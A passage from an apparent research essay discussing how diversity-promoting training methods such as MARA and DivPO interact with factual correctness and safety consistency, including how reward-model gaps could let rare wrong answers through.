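Many requests have one right answer, and someone who asks for the maximum dose of a medicine needs the correct figure every time. Safety can also depend on consistency. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, a person who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Sorensen and colleagues leave open whether companies can offer models that match a wide range of people while keeping safety limits.

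MARA and DivPO partly answer this objection because they only promote answers that pass a quality test. If only one answer passes, neither method promotes any other. But a reward model that misses a false step in a proof will let wrong answers through, and DivPO would then prefer the rarest of them. On factual questions, where rare answers are more likely to be wrong, this could make a model less reliable. *Verbalized Sampling* reports no loss of factual accuracy or safety from its prompts.

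Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the best single answer and covering the full range of answers may conflict so much that they need separate models. Prompting avoids some of this conflict, since users get a range of answers only when they ask for one. It does much less to reduce the sameness of answers across users, because most people will ask their question once, without requesting a range.
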